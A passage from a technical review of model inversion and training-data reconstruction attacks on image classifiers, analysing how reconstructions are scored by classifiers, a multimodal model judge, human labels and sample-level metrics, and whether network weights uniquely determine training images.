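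Stable answers can also be consistently wrong, especially when the second model comes from the same family as the first.

### The two sets of scores

Four of the 27 set-ups attack defended models and are discussed below with other tests of defences. The table shows nine of the other 23. The first three target a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, and the rest target a VGG16 trained on CelebA. IF-GMI adjusts the generator's internal features as well as the latent code. The "four-network" attack, from *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks*, searches with the target model and three imitations of it.

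| Attack | Generator's pictures | Success by classifier | Success by judge | Judge's successes that the classifier accepts | Judge's failures that the classifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 95% | 90% |
| IF-GMI | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 98% | 95% |
| IF-GMI | artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 91% | 72% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 98% | 99% |
| PLG-MI | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 89% | 88% |
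| Four-network | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% | 90% | 91% |
| Four-network | FFHQ | 63.1% | 55.3% | 64% | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% | 75% | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% | 44% | 41% |

The last two columns matter more than the drop in the totals. In the Plug & Play row, the classifier accepted 95% of the pictures that the judge accepted and 90% of those the judge rejected. The judge therefore accepted 29.4% of the pictures that the classifier accepted, only slightly more than the 28.4% it accepted overall. Excluding the generator trained on artworks, the two columns differed by at most about 8 percentage points for faces, and in four set-ups the classifier accepted a slightly higher share of the pictures that the judge rejected than of those the judge accepted.

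Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual pictures. For Chen and colleagues' attack with CelebA faces, the classifier and the judge differ by less than 4 points overall but disagree on 39% of the pictures. The totals are close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel out.

The classifier did better on subjects other than faces. When Plug & Play reconstructed dog breeds, the classifier accepted 89% of the images the multimodal model judged successful and 61% of those it judged failures. On the objects and animals in CIFAR-100, the figures were 76% and 58%. Dog breeds and objects differ from one another more obviously than faces do, so the classifier and the multimodal model may be more likely to rely on the same features.

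For Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack, the classifier gave 80.94% and the judge gave 72.91%, again with almost no separation (82% against 79%). Ho and colleagues did not test a score-based attack. Such an attack raises the same confidence score as a white-box attack, so it would probably produce the same kind of errors, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The judge also reverses the usual ranking of attacks. It rates Chen and colleagues' older method, which makes 64-by-64-pixel pictures, well above Plug & Play, which makes large, detailed ones. The set-ups differ in private data and target model, so the scores are not directly comparable. The judge may also accept small pictures more readily, because they lack the detail that would show that the person is someone else. Separate error rates for small and large pictures would show whether it does, but the published rates combine all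 the attacks.

### How the judge compares with people

Ho and colleagues treat the success rates calculated from the judge's verdicts as the actual rates. To check the verdicts, they took 30 reconstructions from each of ten set-ups and had four people look at each of the 300 pictures. They kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed and used the majority's verdict as the correct answer.

On these pictures, the judge accepted 59 of the 62 true matches (95.16%) and 35 of the 153 non-matches (22.88%), so more than a third of its acceptances were wrong. People found a match in 29% of the pictures, and the judge found one in 44%.

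The true error rate is probably higher, since the researchers discarded the hardest cases. Because the question was yes-or-no, the 85 missing pictures are those on which people split two against two. They made up 28% of the pictures, compared with the 37.5% expected if everyone had guessed at random. Many reconstructions evidently fell between a clear likeness and a clear failure, which a yes-or-no success rate cannot represent.

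The judge's false positive rate was also five times the 4.41% it had on real photographs of different people. A failed reconstruction is harder to judge than a photograph of a random stranger, because the attack has made it more like the victim in at least some respects. Features that mislead classifiers may also mislead Gemini to some extent. The cause is uncertain for the same reason as in the control with natural faces.

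A separate table in the supplement, also based on human labels, reports a false positive rate of 15.13% for the judge and 43.70% for the evaluation classifier. These rates cannot come from the same 153 non-matches, because no whole number of pictures out of 153 gives 15.13%. Both would fit a sample of 119, with 18 and 52 pictures wrongly accepted. This table is the most direct evidence that the multimodal judge is better than the evaluation classifier, because it checks both against human labels.

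It also makes the classifier look less bad than the main results do. Measured against the judge's labels, the classifier's false positive rate averages about 77% over the 22 undefended face set-ups and reaches 99% in one of them. The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the judge rejects few true matches, so most of the pictures it rejects should be real failures. The human-labelled sample may have included more pictures from weak attacks or defended models, but Ho and colleagues do not say where the sample came from.

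Some of the same researchers later used all three kinds of judge in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025). They trained vision-language models to name the person in a FaceScrub photograph, then reconstructed faces from those models. Their best attack scored 61.01% with the multimodal judge and 61.21% with workers on Mechanical Turk. The close match is encouraging, though the judges could still have disagreed about individual pictures. If the error rates measured on the 215 pictures had held here, the multimodal judge's score would have been about 67%, so it may have made fewer false acceptances on this attack.

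### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Once the error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them. Let θ be the share of reconstructions that really show the victim. The judge accepts these at its true positive rate (TPR) and the others at its false positive rate (FPR), so the share it accepts overall is

$$p = \theta \times \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \times \text{FPR}$$

Solving for θ gives

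$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it whenever a language model grades the results. Ho and colleagues did not apply it, so the corrected figures in the table are newly calculated from the rates they published. The observed score is 28.37% in every row.

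| Source of the error rates | True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 labelled reconstructions | 95.16% | 22.88% | 8% |
| Separate table of human labels | 95.16% (assumed) | 15.13% | 17% |
| Real FaceScrub photographs | 93.84% | 4.41% | 27% |

Most of the 28.37% could therefore be the judge's own mistakes. This conclusion depends heavily on testing the judge on reconstructions, since using the rates from real photographs (last row) leaves the score almost unchanged.

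The corrected figures are imprecise because there are few human labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this. It puts the first estimate between 0% and about 15%, and the second between about 9% and 23% if the sample did contain 119 non-matches.

The correction barely changes the scores of the strongest attacks. The four-network attack's score falls from 79.9% to 79%, because the attack has few failures for the judge to accept by mistake. With the first set of error rates, the raw score is too high whenever the true success rate is below about 83%.

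A success rate of 8% would also change the meaning of the comparison between 95% and 90%. Only about a quarter of the pictures that the judge accepted would really show the victim, so the comparison would mostly be between failures and other failures. The judge's errors would then partly explain why the classifier could not separate the two groups. The main criticism of the classifier, that it accepts too many pictures, would still hold, because it accepted 91% of them and the correction only lowers the number it should have accepted.

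### Error rates that differ between attacks

The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates in every set-up, but one of Ho and colleagues' results rules this out. When the IF-GMI attack used a generator trained on 1,336 artistic portraits, the judge accepted only 1.56% of the reconstructions. If it wrongly accepted 22.88% of failures here too, it would have accepted about that share of the reconstructions even if all of them had failed. The formula therefore gives an impossible success rate of −29%. The 1.56% acceptance rate is even lower than the 4.41% for real photographs of strangers.

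The judge presumably rejects images that look like paintings easily, and it may do so even when they capture the victim's features, so the true success rate here could be higher than 1.56%. Either way, error rates measured on a mixture of attacks do not apply to each attack separately.

This matters most when researchers compare two attacks. Suppose both succeed 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of the successes from each. If it wrongly accepts 5% of one attack's failures and 23% of the other's, their measured success rates will be 23% and 37%. The second attack looks much stronger only because its failures are more convincing to the judge.

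*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem for language models that grade written answers. Using one set of error rates for two systems can introduce a bias, which grows as the gap between the judge's true and false positive rates shrinks. In a test on biology questions, the corrected comparison favoured the worse of two models with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system before relying on a shared correction. For model inversion, this would mean collecting human labels for every attack, generator and picture size under comparison. Ho and colleagues sampled thirty pictures per set-up, which would be too few to estimate these rates precisely.

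The error rates may also depend on who is in the photographs. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested small open multimodal models on whether two sets of face pictures showed the same person. It reports the equal error rate, the point at which a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. For Qwen2-VL-7B, this was 8.54% on one collection and 34.39% on another. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of pictures per person, which averaged 20 in the first collection and fewer than 4 in the second. Errors also varied with ethnicity and gender, and which group had the most errors depended on the model and the collection.

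These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so their error rates do not apply to Gemini. But no model in the study came close to dedicated face-recognition systems, and *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) also found that multimodal models lag behind specialised ones when a task requires high precision. A face-recognition network trained on other people would make a useful third judge because it is built to tell similar faces apart and, like Gemini, has not been trained to choose among the people in the private data.

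In all these errors, a judge wrongly accepts a picture, but a classifier can also miss a real likeness. Smith and colleagues gave the same reconstructions to two evaluation classifiers, and one accepted 43.0% while the other accepted 90.1%. Replacing the usual classifier therefore doesn't always lower the measured leak.

### When the class names are unknown

Ho and colleagues' judge needs photographs of the victim. An attacker who has captured a classifier may not even know what its classes are, because the model returns only numbered outputs. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, tries to work out what each output stands for. The researchers designed the pipeline to test military image classifiers, with no human looking at the pictures. It attacks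 every class repeatedly and then calculates four percentages:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for each reconstruction, and a text classifier turns the captions into possible class names. The first percentage is the share of correct names.
2. Another vision-language model matches the reconstructions directly to a list of names. The second percentage is the share it matches correctly.
3. An evaluation classifier labels the reconstructions, which gives the usual attack accuracy. Unlike the standard judge, it learns from different photographs than the target model.
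4. The evaluation classifier trains further on the reconstructions and then labels the private photographs. This is the knowledge extraction score described above.

The risk score is the average of the four. Shumaker and colleagues call a score below 55% low risk and a score above 65% high risk.

The pipeline worked well on STL-10, a collection with ten classes of everyday objects and animals. For a VGG16 target model, the captions gave the right class 75% of the time and direct matching 90%, and the risk score was 69%. The matching step chose from the true class names in these tests, so the 90% shows that the pictures were recognisable with the right list, which is easier than working out the class names without one.

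The results on five types of military vehicle were very different:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Class name from captions | 14.64% |
| Direct matching to names | 25.84% |
| Evaluation classifier | 100% |
| Knowledge extraction | 23.28% |
| Average (risk score) | 40.94% |

The evaluation classifier accepted every reconstruction, while the other three measures averaged 21%, about what random guessing among five classes would give (20%). The same classifier had recognised only 69.77% of real test photographs. Training it on separate pictures therefore did not prevent the kind of error Ho and colleagues describe, possibly because it still had the same task as the target model. Shumaker and colleagues add that the attack keeps only pictures the target model classifies correctly, and cite Ho and colleagues' finding that attack accuracy does not capture what a picture visibly shows.

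The low scores from the vision-language models are not evidence of privacy either, because these models also did poorly on real photographs of the vehicles. The standard captioning model was right 36.3% of the time and the standard matching model 11%. A model that cannot recognise a real tank will also miss a perfect reconstruction of one. After further training on the vehicle pictures, the two models reached 70.2% and 36% on real photographs, and their scores on the reconstructions rose to 27.66% and 33.18%. For that test, the researchers had also trained the image generator on the target model's own training data, so part of the rise reflects private information they had given the attack.

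## Matching reconstructions to individual training images

The evaluations described so far mostly test whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Melis, Song and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018). They argue that an attack breaches the privacy of the training data only if it reveals more about the training records than about other members of the same class. For example, a typical face for the class "female" reveals nothing about any woman in the data. If a class contains only one person's photographs, the attack would have to reveal something about the photographs used in training, beyond what the person looks like.

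This standard requires comparing reconstructions with individual training images. Wen et al. and Li et al. have separately proposed measures for doing so.

### Reconstructing a whole data set

Wen and colleagues define a reconstruction attack as a procedure A that takes a target model m and the attacker's other knowledge k, and returns as many images as the training set contains:

$$D_{rec} = A^k(m), \quad |D_{rec}| = |D_{tar}|$$

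Here $D_{tar}$ is the full training set or, if the owner retrains the model on new data, only the new images. The size limit matters because an attacker who could output every possible image would include every training image without learning anything. Attackers may generate extra images and keep the best, provided they choose without using the training data. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of reconstructions from 5,000 to 40,000, the quality of the reconstructions barely changed, but they matched many more of the training images.

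An attack achieves "exact" reconstruction if the distance between the two sets is zero, and "approximate" reconstruction if it is at most some ε, so the definition depends on the choice of distance. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) suggest that no single definition may fit every case. They instead look for conditions that guarantee protection and, separately, for attacks that clearly show there is none.

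### Nearest matches and coverage

Wen and colleagues set four requirements for a measure. It should produce a number, give the same number each time for the same images, reflect how closely individual images match, and reflect how much of the training set the attack recovers. They argue that each earlier measure fails at least one of these requirements. For example, pixel comparisons depend on which pairs the evaluator chooses, and feature distances depend on the network that computes the features. They object to training a new classifier on the reconstructions, the idea behind the knowledge extraction score, because images resembling random noise can also train an accurate classifier.

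They propose two measures. The dataset-level measure is FID. The sample-level measure starts by matching each reconstruction x to the most similar training image of the same class, f(x). It then reports the average distance d between matched images, and the coverage α, which is the share of training images that at least one reconstruction matched:

$$\text{S-Dis} = \frac{1}{|D_{rec}|}\sum_{x \in D_{rec}} d(x, f(x)), \qquad \alpha = \frac{|f(D_{rec})|}{|D_{tar}|}$$

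Matching can use MSE as the distance, or a similarity measure such as SSIM or PSNR. In the tables, coverage appears in brackets after each value. An entry of 0.161 (18.54%) under SSIM means that the matched pairs had an average SSIM of 0.161 and that the matches involved 18.54% of the training images. The attack did not necessarily recover those images, because every reconstruction has a nearest match, however poor.

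### Ten attacks on growing training sets

The benchmark used faces from CelebA, objects and animals from CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits from MNIST. For CelebA, Wen and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people, using 1 to 20 photographs of each. They gave 30,000 other images to the attacks that need public data.

Eight of the ten attacks target the full training set, including Bias-Rec, which reconstructs images from the network's weights. The other two, Updates-Leak and Deep-Leakage, target only the 100 images used to update a model. Updates-Leak compares the model's scores before and after the update, and Deep-Leakage inverts gradients. The table shows results for VGG16 face classifiers trained on 1,000 and 20,000 images.

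| Attack | FID, 1,000 → 20,000 | PSNR, 1,000 → 20,000 | Coverage by PSNR, 20,000 | Coverage by SSIM, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 attack | 362 → 337 | 8.0 → 9.0 | 10.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepDream | 337 → 370 | 9.2 → 14.0 | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepInversion | 287 → 235 | 9.7 → 11.3 | 15.7% | 22.5% |
| *The Secret Revealer* | 117 → 93 | 9.1 → 10.7 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 122 → 98 | 9.2 → 11.6 | 15.4% | 18.9% |
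| PLG-MI | 128 → 85 | 9.4 → 11.5 | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 344 → 358 | 11.3 → 14.3 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Bias-Rec | 328 → 315 | 9.8 → 10.4 | 0.6% | 24.3% |
| Updates-Leak | 192 → 260 | 13.2 → 12.5 | 6% | 5% |
| Deep-Leakage | 377 → 383 | 11.0 → 11.2 | 2% | 52% |

No attack came close to reconstructing a training image exactly. As the training set grew, the matched pairs usually became more similar, but coverage fell from 100% for most attacks. Wen and colleagues conclude from the falling coverage that current attacks capture general information about the training set but few details of individual images.

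Both trends, however, come partly from the matching itself. With 1,000 images, each person has one photograph and one reconstruction, so the two must match and coverage is 100% even if the reconstruction is noise. With 20 photographs per person, coverage can be as low as 5%. Each reconstruction also has 20 candidates to match, so the nearest one is closer even if the reconstruction is no better. PLG-MI's coverage by PSNR fell from 56.1% at 2,000 images to 13.5% at 20,000, but the number of photographs matched per person rose from 1.1 to 2.7.

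High coverage isn't evidence of success either. If 20 reconstructions each matched one of a person's 20 photographs at random, they would cover an average of 1 − (19/20)^20, or about 64%, of the photographs. The 2015 attack has the highest SSIM coverage in the table, at 54.8%, but its reconstructions look poor, and its matches are probably close to random.

DeepDream had the opposite problem on CIFAR-10. Against a classifier trained on 20,000 images, its reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.688, far above any other attack's. But coverage was 0.07%, meaning all 20,000 reconstructions matched the same 14 training images. DeepDream favours smooth pictures, so these were probably the plainest images in the training set.

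### Memorisation

Wen and colleagues expected attacks to work better on models that had memorised more of their training data. They use a definition from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which compares models trained with and without a given image. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_D(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{D \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $f_D$ is a model trained on the full data set D, and $f_{D \setminus i}$ is one trained without image i. If models label a photograph correctly 99% of the time when it is in the training data and 69% of the time when it isn't, its memorisation score is 0.30. Wen and colleagues averaged the scores of 1,000 training images to get a score for each model.

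Earlier research had found that memorised records are easier targets for membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. In principle, an attacker with a good enough membership test could reconstruct the training set by testing every possible image. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a version of this for a finite list of candidates, provided the test almost never accepts a wrong one. If 1,000 of 100 million candidates were training images, a test that wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the others would return about 100,000 images that were not in the training set. For real photographs, the list of candidates would be far too long to search.

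As the number of photographs per person rose from 1 to 20, the VGG16 classifier's memorisation score fell from 1.000 to 0.301. FID did not consistently worsen as memorisation fell. For *The Secret Revealer*, it improved from 117 to 93. FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, which may explain part of that improvement.

### A language model in place of human viewers

Wen and colleagues suspected that the measures did not capture some differences that people would see. Because human inspection was too expensive, they used GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI. They took 1,000 CelebA photographs that were in all six training sets and used PSNR to select a closely matching reconstruction of each photograph from every set. They then gave GPT-4o each original with its six reconstructions and asked it five times which was most similar. Random choice would select each training-set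 size 16.7% of the time.

| | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs per person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Memorisation (VGG16) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.862 | 0.539 | 0.386 | 0.301 |
| *The Secret Revealer* chosen | 33.5% | 18.5% | 19.4% | 13.7% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| PLG-MI chosen | 28.3% | 14.2% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| PLG-MI chosen, Swin classifier | 12.0% | 36.9% | 25.1% | 19.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% |

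The first two attacks, both on VGG16, did best on the smallest training set and worst on the largest. PLG-MI on Swin, a transformer network (last row), did badly on the smallest set. Wen and colleagues attribute this to transformers needing more data to train well. Two other multimodal models, InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7, also rated PLG-MI most successful on the smallest set when it attacked a VGG16 classifier pretrained on other data.

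Wen and colleagues conclude that memorisation is strongly correlated with reconstruction performance, but some of the results fit that conclusion less well. When the number of photographs per person rose from one to two, memorisation on VGG16 hardly changed, but GPT-4o chose PLG-MI's reconstructions half as often. When it rose from two to ten, memorisation fell by almost half, yet GPT-4o chose the reconstructions more often.

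A simpler explanation for the advantage of the smallest set is that when a person has only one training photograph, the attack has no other pictures to blend with it, so reconstructing the class means reconstructing that photograph. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this case as the exception to its view that inversion reveals classes rather than training data.

GPT-4o also had to choose one of the six reconstructions even if none resembled the original. Its choices therefore rank the training-set sizes but don't show that any attack recovered a photograph.

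Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that some attacks extract information from the model. They added a black square to the corner of some training images and attacked the resulting classifier. DeepInversion and *The Secret Revealer* clearly reproduced the square. DeepInversion uses no outside images, so its square must have come from the model. Evaluators can use planted marks as a reference answer, but recovering a mark shared by many images does not show that an attack can recover any individual image.

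### The Diversity and Distance Composite Score

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, object that the usual measures rate the quality of the reconstructions instead of measuring how exposed each training image is. Average distance and attack accuracy both ignore variety, so copying one photograph five times scores as well as copying five different ones.

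FID responds to variety, but redundant reconstructions can distort it. Suppose two training images have the feature values 0 and 1, and an attack returns one copy of the first and three of the second. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.43, so FID rises from 0 to about 0.07, even though the attack has recovered both images. Inversion attacks often produce near-duplicates because they optimise each image separately, and many searches end at similar images.

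The Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS) also matches every reconstruction to its nearest training image, but then averages over the training images. Let $S_i$ be the set of distances from training image i to the reconstructions matched to it. The score is

$$\text{DDCS}_{best} = \frac{1}{|D_{tar}|}\sum_{i:\, S_i \neq \emptyset} \frac{1}{\min(S_i) + c}$$

An unmatched training image adds nothing to the sum. The constant c stops the fraction from becoming huge when a distance is close to zero. A second version, $\text{DDCS}_{avg}$, uses the average distance in $S_i$ instead of the smallest. Li and colleagues measure distance with LPIPS.

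They tested DDCS on artificial "attacks" made from real training photographs. As they raised the number of different photographs per person, DDCS rose while attack accuracy stayed near 100%. When they included every photograph and added more and more duplicates, FID got steadily worse while DDCS stayed high.

They then compared real attacks on two VGG16 classifiers, one trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people and the other on dog breeds. Their own attack combines pictures from an ordinary generator with pictures from one adapted to the target model. The coverage column uses a stricter definition from Naeem, Oh and colleagues' *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). A training image counts as covered only if a reconstruction is at least as close to it as its k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number the evaluator chooses.

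| Data and attack | Attack accuracy | FID | Coverage | $\text{DDCS}_{avg}$ | $\text{DDCS}_{best}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: Plug & Play | 97.7% | 48.4 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Faces: Li and colleagues | 97.7% | 47.6 | 39% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Dogs: Plug & Play | 45.7% | 57.6 | 6% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dogs: Li and colleagues | 44.2% | 57.2 | 8% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On faces, the two attacks have the same accuracy, but the new one matches more of the training photographs. Part of the gain could come from the number of pictures generated, since Li and colleagues also found that generating more per person raises DDCS. Most training images still remained unmatched, and these tended to have more complex features. Li and colleagues suggest that model owners concentrate on protecting the matched images.

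An unmatched training image may still be exposed, because a reconstruction can resemble it closely yet be slightly closer to another image. The matching also covers the whole training set, so a reconstruction meant to show one person can score well by resembling a photograph of someone else. This may be why a weaker attack in the same study scored slightly higher on one face classifier (0.424) than on another (0.416), although its accuracy was lower there (32% versus 50%).

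### One generic face and ten photographs

Suppose the training set holds ten photographs of a woman that differ in pose, lighting and expression. If each photograph is 1.0 away from a generic picture of her face, in its own independent direction, then the photographs are 1.41 away from each other. The generic picture is therefore closer to every photograph than any two photographs are to each other.

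One attack returns ten near-copies of the generic face. Small accidental differences determine which photograph each copy matches, and together the copies match six of the ten photographs. A second attack returns only copies of three photographs, all almost perfect, at a distance of 0.1.

| Measure | Generic face | Three photographs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from each photograph to the nearest reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.02 |
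| Average distance from each reconstruction to the nearest photograph | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Coverage (Wen and colleagues) | 60% | 30% |
| DDCS with c = 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| DDCS with c = 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

The generic face recovers no pose, expression or background, yet it is the nearest match for all ten photographs. Its average distance is 1.00, compared with 1.41 between real photographs. Measured from the photographs, its average distance is slightly lower than that of the attack that exposed three of them. The generic face also scores better on coverage and on DDCS with c = 1, the value Li and colleagues used in their artificial tests. A smaller c reverses the DDCS ranking because it gives more weight to very close matches.

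*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) counts a generated image as memorised only if the nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule would separate the two attacks, because the ratio of these distances is close to 1 for the generic face and about 0.07 for the recovered photographs. But it would miss a perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest images would be equally close.

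Another check is to compare the reconstructions with an equal number of photographs of the same woman that the model never saw, much as the warfarin study compared training patients with others. The generic face would be about as close to those as to the training photographs. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) makes the same comparison for artificial records that imitate real ones. On people outside the training data, the attack did about equally well with two record generators, scoring 72.1 and 73.7. But the gap between people in the training data and people outside it was 13.5 points for one generator, TabDDPM, and about an eighth of that for the other.

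### Harm without a copied photograph

A gap of zero would satisfy Melis and colleagues, but the woman in the example could still be identified from a reconstruction. Someone who wants to recognise her in the street doesn't need her training photographs, and a typical picture of her face may be more useful than an exact copy of a training photograph taken in odd lighting. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday likewise point out that a visually imperfect face can still reveal who someone is. The 2015 line-up tested for this harm.

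How much a typical image of a class reveals depends on the class. Li and colleagues accept that in face recognition it can expose a person's appearance, while for a diagnostic model it may show only what a well-known disease looks like. In the diagnostic case, a patient's privacy depends on whether the attack can recover their particular scan. Individual photographs matter for faces too, because they can reveal hairstyles, accessories and expressions that a typical image leaves out.

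The memorisation score is also a poor guide to this harm because it measures the effect of removing one photograph at a time. With 20 photographs of a person, the model can learn much the same face from the other 19, which helps explain why the average score is only 0.30. A model trained without any of the 20 could not learn to name that person. A score based on removing all of a person's photographs would therefore stay close to 1 for any model that reliably recognises its training photographs. It would better measure what people risk by taking part, since someone who withdraws from a data set would normally withdraw all of their photographs.

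## Recovering training data from a network's weights when many data sets fit

Most attacks described so far search for an image that a classifier scores highly, which tends to produce an image representing a class. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, instead used equations relating a network's weights to its training images, and tried to work backwards from the weights to the images. They recovered dozens of individual training images from small networks. Later research found that other sets of images can satisfy the same equations, so an attacker may not know which of the recovered images are real.

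### Weights as a sum over training images

The attack targets classifiers with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The network Φ returns a single number whose sign gives the class. Its units are ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise return zero. The theory also requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. If gradient descent with very small steps keeps training such a network after it classifies every training image correctly, the weights approach a direction in which

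$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights and $x_i$ is a training image. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ measures how the output for that image would change if each weight changed slightly. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero except for images on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes, so those are the only images the attack could recover.

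An attacker who has the weights starts with random images, at least twice as many as the training set might contain, and labels half of them 1 and half −1. The search adjusts the images and their multipliers to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. It also penalises negative multipliers and pixel values outside the allowed range.

Each weight supplies one equation. The main network for colour images had about 4.07 million weights, while 1,000 candidate images and their multipliers have about 3.07 million unknown values. Haim and colleagues gave this surplus of equations as a reason to expect success, but acknowledged that nothing guarantees a unique solution. Wen and colleagues, who call the attack Bias-Rec in their benchmark, go further than the original paper by describing it as a proof that the training data can be fully recovered under certain assumptions.

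### Selecting the best matches

Haim and colleagues trained one network to separate animals from vehicles in 500 CIFAR-10 images, and another to separate odd from even digits in 500 MNIST images. They attacked each network 100 times with different settings. Each run produced 1,000 candidates, or 100,000 in all. Some candidates converged to training images and others ended as noise. The researchers then processed the candidates as follows:

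1. They rescaled the pixels of every candidate to lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each real training image, they computed its correlation with every candidate.
3. They averaged all the candidates whose correlation was at least 90% of the best one's.
4. They measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between this average and the training image, sorted the pairs and printed the best 45.

Every step after the first uses the real training images, which an attacker does not have. Averaging can also remove noise, so a printed picture may be better than any single candidate.

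The matches are still good evidence that the weights encode individual images. Haim and colleagues also searched for the closest matches among the first layer's 1,000 sets of weights, each the size of an image, and only three or four resembled a training image. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the dozens of close matches among the reconstructions, although that pool was much larger.

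But the attacker has 100,000 candidates and no list of the real images. The 45 printed pairs show that some candidates are genuine but not what share, which an attacker needs to know before trusting any one of them. Selecting the best matches afterwards therefore gives some information about recall, as defined earlier, but none about precision.

A smaller experiment in the same paper was closer to a real attacker's situation. The training set was 20 points on a circle, and the attack started from 100 random points. Haim and colleagues discarded points with a multiplier below 5, then removed near-duplicates. This left all 20 training points, slightly displaced. Neither step required knowing the training points, though an attacker would have to guess the cut-off. Ordinary model inversion found seven of the 20.

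Evaluators could test images the same way. The attacker would submit a fixed number of candidates, ranked by their multipliers or by how often separate runs agree, before the evaluator compares them with the training set.

### Building another data set that fits

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) shows how to turn one solution of the equation into others. For inputs that switch on the same ReLU units, the gradient has the form Ax + c, where A and c are the same for all of them. A group of such inputs with the same label therefore affects the equation only through the sum of their multipliers and the sum of the inputs weighted by those multipliers. Any other group with the same two sums fits equally well, provided it has the same label and switches on the same units.

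An attacker's solution can therefore merge two training points into their weighted average, or split one point into two on opposite sides of it.

Suppose images have only two pixels, and the second is 0 in every training image. The training set is (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Consider the network

$$\Phi(x) = v_1 \max(w_1 \cdot x, 0) + v_2 \max(w_2 \cdot x, 0)$$

with $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_1 = 1$, $w_2 = (-1, 0)$ and $v_2 = -1$. It satisfies the equation when both multipliers are 1. Only the first unit is on for the point (1, 0), and for that unit the equation requires $v_1 = \lambda (w_1 \cdot x)$ and $w_1 = \lambda v_1 x$. Both hold. The point can now be split:

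1. Replace (1, 0) with (1, 3) and (1, −3), and give each a multiplier of ½.
2. The first unit receives an input of 1 from each new point, so $v_1$ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, as before.
3. The weighted sum of the new points is ½(1, 3) + ½(1, −3) = (1, 0), so $w_1$ is also unchanged.
4. The network's output is 1 for both new points, as it was for the original, so both lie on the margin.

Replacing 3 with 3,000 changes none of these results. Splitting (−1, 0) the same way gives a data set that fits the weights perfectly but contains neither original point.

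Refael and colleagues proved that this works for any two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the equation exactly, as long as the training points leave at least one direction unused. The first layer's weights are sums of training points, so moving a point at right angles to all of them changes no unit's input. The false data set can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true one. The images Haim and colleagues used meet the condition on the data, because any 500 CIFAR-10 images leave at least 2,572 of the 3,072 directions unused, but their main networks had three layers. If the data nearly leave a direction unused, points can still be split, but the guaranteed distance is limited.

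*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes the same limit in statistical terms. Perfect reconstruction is possible only if the model's sufficient statistic, the summary of the data that determines the model, is the whole data set. In the two-pixel example, that summary contains the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) but not the points themselves.

### How much a little prior knowledge helps

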